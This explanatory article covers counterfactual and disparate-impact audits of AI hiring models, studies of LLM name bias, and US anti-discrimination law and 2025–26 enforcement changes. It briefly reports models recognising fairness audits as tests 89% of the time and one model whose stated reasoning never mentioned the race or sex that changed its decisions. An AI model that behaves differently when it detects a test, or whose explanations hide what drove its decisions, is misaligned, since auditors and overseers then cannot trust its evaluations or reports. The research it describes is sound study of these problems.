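Most of these repairs rely on a record of each applicant's sex or race, and a résumé usually lists neither. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can still infer the applicant's group from a first name, a pronoun or membership of a student society. To test such a model, auditors change only one of these details and check whether the decision changes.

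### Matched job applications

Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone tried it on a language model. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively black names, such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67. Because the names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, so the gap must come from the names.

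In the experiment, each employer usually received four different résumés, two with each kind of name, and none saw the same résumé under both names. It therefore measures the average effect of a name but, unlike a swap test, can't identify a résumé that would have received a different response under the other name. An auditor can run a swap test on a language model by sending it the same résumé twice with different names, which a human recruiter would notice.

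The size of the effect also depended on the quality of the résumés. Among weaker résumés, the callback rates were 8.50% for white names and 6.19% for black names, a ratio of 0.73. Among stronger ones, the rates were 10.79% and 6.70%, a ratio of 0.62, because a better résumé helped white applicants much more. An audit that used only weak résumés would have found a smaller disparity at the same employers.

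### What a name signals besides race

A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records, which show the education of mothers who chose each first name, and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate. This makes class a less likely explanation for their results with those names and employers, but it doesn't show how a language model responds to a different list. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that their test of language models can't separate race from class, and that names also differ in how foreign they seem.

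Names go in and out of fashion, so they also signal age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names given to babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. People born in those years were in their twenties during the experiment and are now around 50. An auditor who reuses the list can partly avoid this problem by stating the same age on both résumés.

A name may also fail to signal race. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively black names in the birth records, but people surveyed in Chicago often didn't perceive them that way, so Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped them. They preferred names to memberships of minority organisations because they thought memberships might convey even more information besides race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added alumni groups to anonymous résumés, comparing two historically black colleges,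 Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. They note that a college's name may signal prestige as well as race.

### Why a ratio from matched résumés can pass

When every résumé appears in both versions, the two groups have identical qualifications, so the composition part of the parity gap is zero, as in Galhotra and colleagues' theorem about all possible inputs. A disparate-impact ratio calculated from these pairs therefore measures only the direct part of the gap, and it can pass even when the ratio among real applicants fails.

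Suppose a screener calls back everyone with a strong résumé, nobody with a weak one, and people with borderline résumés only if they have white-sounding names. An auditor tests it on 100 résumés, submitting each once with a white-sounding name and once with a black-sounding one. An employer uses it on 2,000 real applicants.

| | Strong | Borderline | Weak | Called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test résumés with white names | 50 | 2 | 48 | 52 |
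| Test résumés with black names | 50 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Real white applicants | 500 | 20 | 480 | 520 |
| Real black applicants | 300 | 20 | 680 | 300 |

The auditor finds a flip rate of 2% and a ratio of 50/52, or 0.96. Among the real applicants, the ratio is 300/520, or 0.58. The gap there is 22 percentage points, of which 2 are the direct part and 20 are the composition part. The auditor's ratio is correct for the test résumés, but it does not measure the composition part.

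The paired ratio also depends on which résumés the auditor picks. With 4 strong résumés, 2 borderline ones and 94 weak ones, the same screener would call back 6 résumés with white names and 4 with black names, a ratio of 0.67.

If some résumés appear in only one version, the comparison can again reflect differences in qualifications. This happened when Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the instructions changed a model's ratings. Under the new wording, black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was only 0.01 points.

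### The ManpowerGroup audit

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, report both a flip rate and an "impact ratio" for a résumé-ranking system. Six of the seven authors work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company with a commercial interest in showing that such systems are fair. Their audit, published in August 2026, covers 5 jobs, 100 base candidates and 10 versions of each candidate. It works as follows:

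1. A language model writes neutral résumés, some of which suit the job and some of which don't.
2. It rewrites each résumé nine times, adding details about sex, age, distance from the job, languages and disability, with instructions to keep the skills the same.
3. A language model extracts the role, skills, education and similar information from every résumé.
4. A smaller model turns this information into a list of numbers and scores how closely it matches the job description.
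5. The system ranks the 100 candidates for a job separately within each version, so it compares neutral résumés only with other neutral résumés.

The flip rate is the share of candidates who move into or out of the top 10. The impact ratio is the share of the neutral version's top 10 who are still in the top 10 after the rewrite. Yashwant and colleagues divide this share by the same figure for the neutral version, which is always 1.

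They describe the result as a direct transposition of the four-fifths rule, but it is not a ratio of selection rates. Every version has exactly 10 places for 100 candidates, so every selection rate is 10% and an ordinary disparate-impact ratio would always be 1. Their ratio also repeats the flip rate in another form. If k people drop out of the top 10, k others must replace them. The flip rate is then 2k/100 and the impact ratio is 1 − k/10, so

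impact ratio = 1 − 5 × flip rate.

The published ranges fit this equation exactly, since flip rates of 1.6% and 3.2% give ratios of 0.92 and 0.84. Passing both measures is therefore only one piece of evidence, although the audit counts one as an individual measure and the other as a group measure.

Another serious drawback of ranking each version separately is that it can hide a uniform penalty. If the system deducted the same amount from every older woman's score, the order among the older women would stay the same. No one's decision would flip and the impact ratio would be 1, although in a real, mixed pool the older women would all move down the list. Only the average change in score would reveal the penalty.

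The table shows the results for the nine rewritten versions.

| Measure | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score change | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | All pass |
| Average change in rank, divided by 10 | 0.430 to 0.533 | One borderline |
| Flip rate | 1.6% to 3.2% | All pass |
| Share of the top 10 retained | 0.84 to 0.92 | All pass |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 to 0.92 | All pass |
| Share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | 0.82 to 0.88 | All pass |
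| Ranking quality in the top 15 (nDCG) | 0.780 to 0.844 | Two borderline |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0 to 0.04 | All pass |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0 to 0.04 | All pass |

The neutral version was also borderline on ranking quality. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four were borderline and none failed. Seven of the passes were automatic because they compared the neutral version with itself.

The borderline change in rank occurred in the version describing an older woman with a disability. These candidates moved by an average of 5.3 places in a list of 100, although their average score rose slightly. Yashwant and colleagues rightly conclude that stable scores don't guarantee stable ranks. The three borderline results for ranking quality are less relevant to discrimination, since the neutral version had the same problem.

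The clean result is weak evidence that the system treats people fairly. The extraction step has fields for skills and education but none for a name, age or disability, so many of the added details may never have reached the ranking model. Each rewrite also changed two to four characteristics at once, including languages, which can be a real qualification. Yashwant and colleagues ran the audit only once and have not made the code or résumés public. They present the audit as an illustration of the method and call for repeated trials before anyone relies on such results, including for legal purposes.

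### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide much stronger evidence about names. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. They asked 14 language models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The table gives flip rates and ratios for five of the models, calculated from the published counts.

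| Model | Pairs that flip | "Yes" only for the white name | "Yes" only for the black name | White rate minus black rate (points) | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 5.8% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 15.2% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 1.07 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 11.7% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 7.4% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
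| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 2.3% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 1.01 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured black names, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the original bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their results can't show that other models of that time favoured white applicants.

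All 14 models would pass the four-fifths threshold on race. Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point gap is almost as large as the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, but the employers' ratio was 0.67 because they called back fewer than one applicant in ten. On sex, only Claude 3 Haiku would fail, with yes rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79.

The flip rate ranks the models quite differently from the gap. GPT-5.4-mini flipped three times as often as Gemma-4-31B, but its flips went almost equally in both directions. A more extreme case is GPT-oss-120b, which accepted only about 13% of candidates. As a result, roughly 45% of the people it accepted under one name would have been rejected under the other, even though its ratio was 1.01.

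### Why audits of language models disagree

Other audits have found biases that differ in direction and size. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) includes one study in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran later tested whether the form of the question could explain why audits disagree.

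Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 12 invented applications each for jobs, loans and emergency medical care, which they put under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between a minority group and white applicants showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applications with black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and the rates of yes decisions for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points.

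Ranking did not reverse the result. After extra tests, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a hiring penalty for black names larger than about 0.05 places in a list of four. Their data on loans and medical care were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk had found.

The rankings also show that an audit can fail when models recognise it as a test. When the four applications differed only in name, only in hobby or only in neighbourhood, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked the purpose of such a request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had to mix applications of different quality, balancing them so that each race appeared equally often at each level. In those mixed lists, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or sex that they measured.

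The evidence better supports realistic context as an explanation. Karvonen and Marks tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet with instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, three leading commercial models favoured black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

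Because the same models gave different results with and without the context, the context must have caused the difference. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity in Meta's description, but removing it left the bias about the same. Vohra and Ravikiran may have found so little bias because they used minimal prompts, but they also used newer models, and comparing the two studies can't separate these explanations.

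The models' stated reasons did not help find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks had more success altering the models' internal calculations. They found the patterns of activity that distinguished the groups and fixed them at a midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. Like the repairs that average two scores, this targets the direct part of the gap and would leave real differences in work experience alone.

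Some conflicts come from the choice of groups and cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés from Singapore, in which languages still revealed ethnicity and hobbies revealed sex. Résumés associated with Chinese and white men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women, whereas in most American name tests, recent models have favoured women and black applicants. In a Japanese test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women that almost disappeared when the researchers removed the names. Telling the five models to ignore gender did not reduce the preference in any of them.

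An audit can also miss bias that enters before the final decision. Some hiring systems ask a model to summarise a résumé and then judge the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing a candidate's name led to subtle differences in how models described them, which made later hiring decisions less stable. An auditor who gives the original résumé straight to the decision model would not detect this.

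### Developers' own evaluations

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a language model to write questions about decisions such as whether to offer someone a job or grant a visa, then varied the person's demographic details. Anthropic reports that Claude 2.0 showed both positive and negative discrimination in some settings, and that careful instructions greatly reduced both. Karvonen and Marks reused these scenarios and confirmed that such instructions work in simple prompts. The instructions' later failures therefore show that a developer's result may not carry over to a real employer's prompt.

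OpenAI's main published method, described in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), tests whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names, using a second language model to compare the answers. OpenAI also includes a first-person fairness evaluation in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6. These tests are relevant to someone who asks a chatbot for career advice, but they don't show how the model would treat the same person as a job applicant when the user is a recruiter.

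### Flips that have nothing to do with the name

A language model's output is normally partly random, so a decision based on a single query can flip by chance, as it can with randomised repairs. To control for this, testers can submit the unchanged résumé repeatedly and measure how often the decision changes.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often AI systems that make medical decisions change their answers when the input stays the same. They ran 16 invented patient cases through their main system ten times each. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average, with rates from 2.2% for decisions about sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for decisions about urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An audit that reported a flip rate of 9% without this baseline could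 be measuring only chance.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also work out how a real effect adds to the random flips. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of a yes for the two versions of one résumé. With one query for each, the chance of a flip is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)².

The term with the factor ½ is the rate at which two runs on the same version give different answers, averaged over the two versions. The real effect, which is the difference between the two yes rates, adds only its square. If a model answers yes for an applicant 50% of the time under a black name and 60% of the time under a white one, random disagreement averages 49% and the flip rate is 50%. A ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate by just one point, so a flip rate close to the random baseline is not evidence of fairness.

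Random flips don't inflate the net flip rate, because they go both ways and cancel on average, although they make the estimate less precise. Its expected value is p₁(1 − p₀) − p₀(1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₀, or ten points in the example. Randomness also cancels on average in the parity gap, so an unbiased model can have a high flip rate and a disparate-impact ratio near 1.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports both rates for models that grade call-centre workers. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped 10.57% of the time when demographic details changed and never when the input stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same flip rate, 10.88%, but its baseline was 9.00%. The difference is only 1.88 points, but if these were yes-or-no judgements and the baseline applies to both versions, the formula implies that the chance of a yes typically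 shifted by about 14 percentage points, since √0.0188 is about 0.14.

Setting a language model's "temperature" to zero makes it choose the most likely word every time, which should remove the randomness. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, this eliminated disagreement in three of the four models run locally, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave inconsistent answers. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed only 39% of the disagreement in their main system. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero with hosted models and report no repeated runs, so some of their flips may be random. GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, with the same postings and instructions. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is a reason to be cautious about that model's 11.7% flip rate.

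Repeating the unchanged résumé also fails to detect a second kind of flip unrelated to race. A model that always gives the same answer to the same résumé might still accept a borderline applicant called Emily and reject her as Anne, because any change in the text can change a close decision. She would lose the interview because of her name, but not because of her race. An auditor can measure this effect by replacing one white woman's name with another. Vohra and Ravikiran included a version of this control in their rankings by dividing names from a single group into made-up groups.

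## The two tests in discrimination law

A flip, or a ratio below 0.8, does not by itself make a hiring model illegal. American courts recognise two kinds of discrimination that resemble the two tests, but each has conditions that an auditor can't check by querying a model. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute, forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes two theories a worker can use under it. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others, and the worker does not have to prove intent.

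### The but-for question

Courts come closest to the swap test when they ask whether an employer would have treated a person differently but for that person's sex. The Supreme Court asked this in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistics but still found discrimination. Each woman would have kept more of her pay if she had been a man, and many women would not outlive the average man.

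The department replied that equal contributions would have a disparate impact on men, who would collect their pensions for fewer years. In a footnote, the Court answered that any neutral practice affects some group more than another, and that this does not always amount to discrimination. *Manhart* is an early case in which the two tests favoured different policies, and the Court followed the individual test. In Kusner and colleagues' example, a car insurer makes its predictions accurate by correcting for race. Under *Manhart*, an employer that corrected applicants' scores in this way would have trouble defending itself by pointing to the accuracy.

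An employer can fail the but-for test even if it hires women at least as often as men. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire mothers of pre-school children for a factory job but hired fathers of children the same age. Women made up 70–75% of the applicants and 75–80% of the people hired, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was between 1.0 and 1.7. The Court held that the company could not have one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers unless it could show that the difference was a genuine requirement of the job. A model with a product term for sex and having young children could reproduce this pattern, and someone who checked only the ratio would miss it.

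*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) describes the method most clearly. The Court ruled that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates based on sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the but-for test directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are alike in every other way. An employer that fires only the man has fired him partly because of his sex.

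Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that these two employees also differ in sexual orientation. If orientation is held fixed, the comparison is between a gay man and a gay woman, and an employer that fires both has treated them alike. The same dispute arises over whether an image editor should change a person's hair along with their jawline. The majority settled the question for sexual orientation and transgender status under Title VII, but gave no general rule about which features an auditor should hold fixed.

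Gorsuch also considered an employer that fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine. Men and women may fare equally well as groups, but the employer has doubled its liability instead of avoiding it. Similarly, if a model rejects one woman and one man whom it would have accepted had their sex been different, the two flips cancel in the net flip rate, and an auditor who reports only that rate could miss two valid claims.

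### First evidence of disparate impact

The ratio is used under the other theory, disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general intelligence tests for its better jobs. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both excluded far more black workers than white ones.

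Congress wrote this theory into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion in which Justice Department lawyers argue for narrowing it, sets out the procedure that courts now follow:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
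3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A ratio is evidence only for the first step, and it may not be enough for that step. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite, and those in the company's other jobs were mostly white. The Court refused to infer disparate impact from that contrast and required the plaintiffs to identify the employment practice that caused the disparity. Congress reversed another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

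Duke Power applied the same requirements to everyone, so the direct part of the parity-gap equation was zero and the whole gap was composition. A worker can therefore win a disparate-impact case against a group-blind model with a flip rate of zero. In the second step, the court examines whether the employer has a good reason to use the features behind the composition part. Neither a bank's ratio of 0.5 nor its swap test shows whether the bank has such a reason.

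The third step could be the most important for a machine-learning model. If developers can retrain the model without sex or race as inputs and get the same accuracy with a better disparate-impact ratio, the new version is a natural candidate for the alternative. A worker would still need access to the model or its data to show that such a version exists.

### Balanced promotions and discarded exams

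*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned whether a good final ratio excuses a bad ratio at an earlier step. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, then chose among those who passed.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

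Black candidates had the higher promotion rate, but several who had failed the exam sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the final promotion rates were no defence. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't compensate one black candidate for an unjustified barrier by promoting another.

The case was only partly a victory for individual fairness. Connecticut gave everyone the same exam, so changing a candidate's race would not have changed the grade. The candidates' evidence was a group ratio, measured at the exam stage rather than at the end of the process. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that the majority had taken an idea about individuals from disparate treatment and applied it to disparate impact, which concerns groups. He had a point about the logic, but the practical rule is clear. If a model rejects people before a human reviews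 them, the employer needs the ratio for the model's stage, even if the agencies usually look first at the ratio for the whole process.

New Haven, Connecticut, had the opposite problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). On the fire department's exam for promotion to lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate, and the Hispanic pass rate was 0.34 times the white rate. No black candidate ranked high enough for an immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued the city.

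The Court ruled for the firefighters, again by five to four. The city had discarded the results because of the candidates' race, which was disparate treatment. It could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Besides a low ratio, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the city had ample reason to doubt the exams.

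A swap test would not have found this discrimination. The city discarded everyone's results, so changing the race on one firefighter's file would not have affected the decision. The city would have kept the results if the racial makeup of the successful candidates had been different, but a swap test changes only one record at a time.

In the most recent of these cases, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that the department had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to provide extra evidence suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against them. A unanimous Supreme Court rejected that requirement. Lohia and colleagues' b_i is consistent with the ruling because it counts a flip whichever group benefits, whereas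 an audit that checks only the unprivileged group is not. Most of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured black names, and a white applicant whom an employer rejected for that reason would face the same standard of proof as a black applicant.

*Ames* was a disparate-treatment case. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the reasoning in *Ames* also covers disparate impact, so that white or male workers could use a ratio as evidence too. That reading would match the two-sided version of the ratio test.

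### Where the comparison with the law breaks down

A swap test measures how a model behaves, while disparate treatment normally depends on what an employer intended. The difference matters little if the employer knowingly gives the model each applicant's sex. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court held that a battery maker's policy of barring fertile women from jobs with lead exposure was disparate treatment, even without ill will, because it explicitly classified by sex. The difference matters more when a name unintentionally changes a language model's decision. A flip shows that the name had this effect, but the applicant would still have to connect it to the employer's intent, perhaps by showing that the employer knew about the flips and kept using the model.

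A model that ignores group membership always passes the swap test, but that doesn't give its developer a legal defence. In *Bostock*, Justice Gorsuch imagined an application form with a single box to tick for anyone who is either black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks it never learns any applicant's race or religion, but still discriminates intentionally. The same reasoning should apply to a developer who chooses a proxy to exclude a group.

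Title VII can also apply when changing a worker's sex would not change the decision. Under another 1991 amendment, a worker can establish a violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Suppose a woman scores 0.30 on a hiring model, would score 0.45 as a man, and needs 0.5 to get an interview. She is rejected either way, so b_i = 0, but her soft bias score is 0.15. If she could also prove the necessary intent, she might win a declaration and legal fees. The employer could avoid paying damages by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The soft score is more relevant than b_i to this kind of claim.

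The same year, Congress limited how employers can correct a disparity. Title VII forbids them to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. If a résumé-scoring model counts as such a test, the ban probably rules out both the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate and reject-option classification. IBM's algorithm is also risky in hiring, because it changes decisions only for people recorded as unprivileged. Arévalo and Oliva's averaging looks safer, because it applies the same formula to everyone and the result doesn't depend on the person's own group.

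Group-blind training falls between the two. The majority in *Ricci* wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. A developer who reduces a disparity during training could rely on this passage. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the much stricter view that even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to change the racial balance. The office cites, among other authorities, a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, so the question is less settled than its opinion suggests.

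### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned the group test. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Justice Department linked its opinion of 9 June 2026 to this order.

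The opinion responds to a request from Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Its central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start choosing people by race. The lawyers reason that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government also may not pressure private employers to do so. They conclude that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination. That phrase comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

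They propose reading three limits into Title VII. First, an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are related to the job. Second, a worker would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than "external factors", caused the disparity. Third, the worker would have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, and any reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness would count in the employer's favour.

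Part of the argument is persuasive. New Haven did discard an exam because of the race of the people who passed, and some employers drop assessments because they fear an investigation. The lawyers' complaint about paperwork is also fair. Under the EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines, an employer that defends a test by showing that it predicts job performance must meet 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

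The proposed limits are harder to reconcile with the 1991 statute. One of its stated purposes was to codify the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost over a diploma requirement and general intelligence tests, which are close to the practices that courts would presume to be job-related under the proposed limits. The phrase "external factors" is also ambiguous. Differences in schooling outside the company explain why the diploma requirement excluded more black workers. If such differences defeated a claim, a group-blind model could almost never cause a disparate impact, because the whole gap in its outcomes comes from differences in the groups' composition.

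The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision that limited liability under the Voting Rights Act to situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has not applied that standard to employment. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in legislation. Critics include former agency leaders, who consider it a risk to employers, as the title of Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) indicates. An employer that stops checking its ratios because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

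### The fate of the Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are the main target. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's summary of the EEOC's regulatory agenda, lists a final rule to rescind the Guidelines and a separate proposed rule to rescind their recordkeeping requirements. Ogletree Deakins points out that the agenda is only a statement of intent and does not change existing law. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a rescission to the White House for review. Law360 describes the guidelines being rescinded as decades old and says they help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which fits the 1978 document. The rescission does not appear to have been published by early December, so the Guidelines seem to be formally in force, although the EEOC considers them unlawful.

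Rescinding the Guidelines will not change Title VII. The EEOC acknowledges in its agenda statement that it can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The Guidelines are the agency's interpretation of the statute, and a court can still treat a low ratio as evidence without them.

The change in recordkeeping could matter more for measurement, because the Guidelines call on employers to keep the counts of applicants and hires that auditors need to calculate selection rates. In July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual EEO-1 report, in which companies with at least 100 employees have counted their workers by sex, race and job category since 1966. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcing the law and believes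 they may promote discrimination. The reports leave out rejected applicants, so they never contained enough information to calculate a disparate-impact ratio, but investigators could use them to decide where to look.

EEOC Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal argued that employers will still need demographic data for disparate-impact analyses, validation studies and state laws, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Lucas countered by citing the Justice Department's opinion. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the agency also revoked its guidance on job applicants' arrest and conviction records in late October. An employer that screens out people with convictions can pass a swap test on race while rejecting a larger share of black applicants, so disparate impact is the usual theory for challenging such a policy.

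### Schools, transport and credit

Other agencies have gone further, and in some areas individuals can't sue over disparate impact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but agencies had added disparate-impact rules. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce those rules, which left enforcement to the agencies.

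The Justice Department removed its own Title VI disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule on 23 July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that the standard had mattered most for school discipline, since black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled. The department will now treat such a disparity as discrimination only if it is intentional. A family that suspects that a school's risk-scoring software disadvantages black pupils can still bring a Title VI claim of intentional discrimination, and a flip would be more useful evidence for that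 claim than a ratio.

In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces credit law against some lenders, stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) describes a similar policy at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

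Borrowers can still bring their own suits against lenders. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. It also warned that a statistical disparity alone is not enough to establish one. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers other loans as well, allows such claims.

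National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stresses that private disparate-impact claims in employment are still available under both Title VII and state law. A worker has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but the agency can't block the suit by declining to act. Some states have added rules for software. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A ratio is relevant evidence under the first rule because that rule is about effects, while the second rule covers postcodes, which the swap test leaves unchanged.

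### Mobley v. Workday

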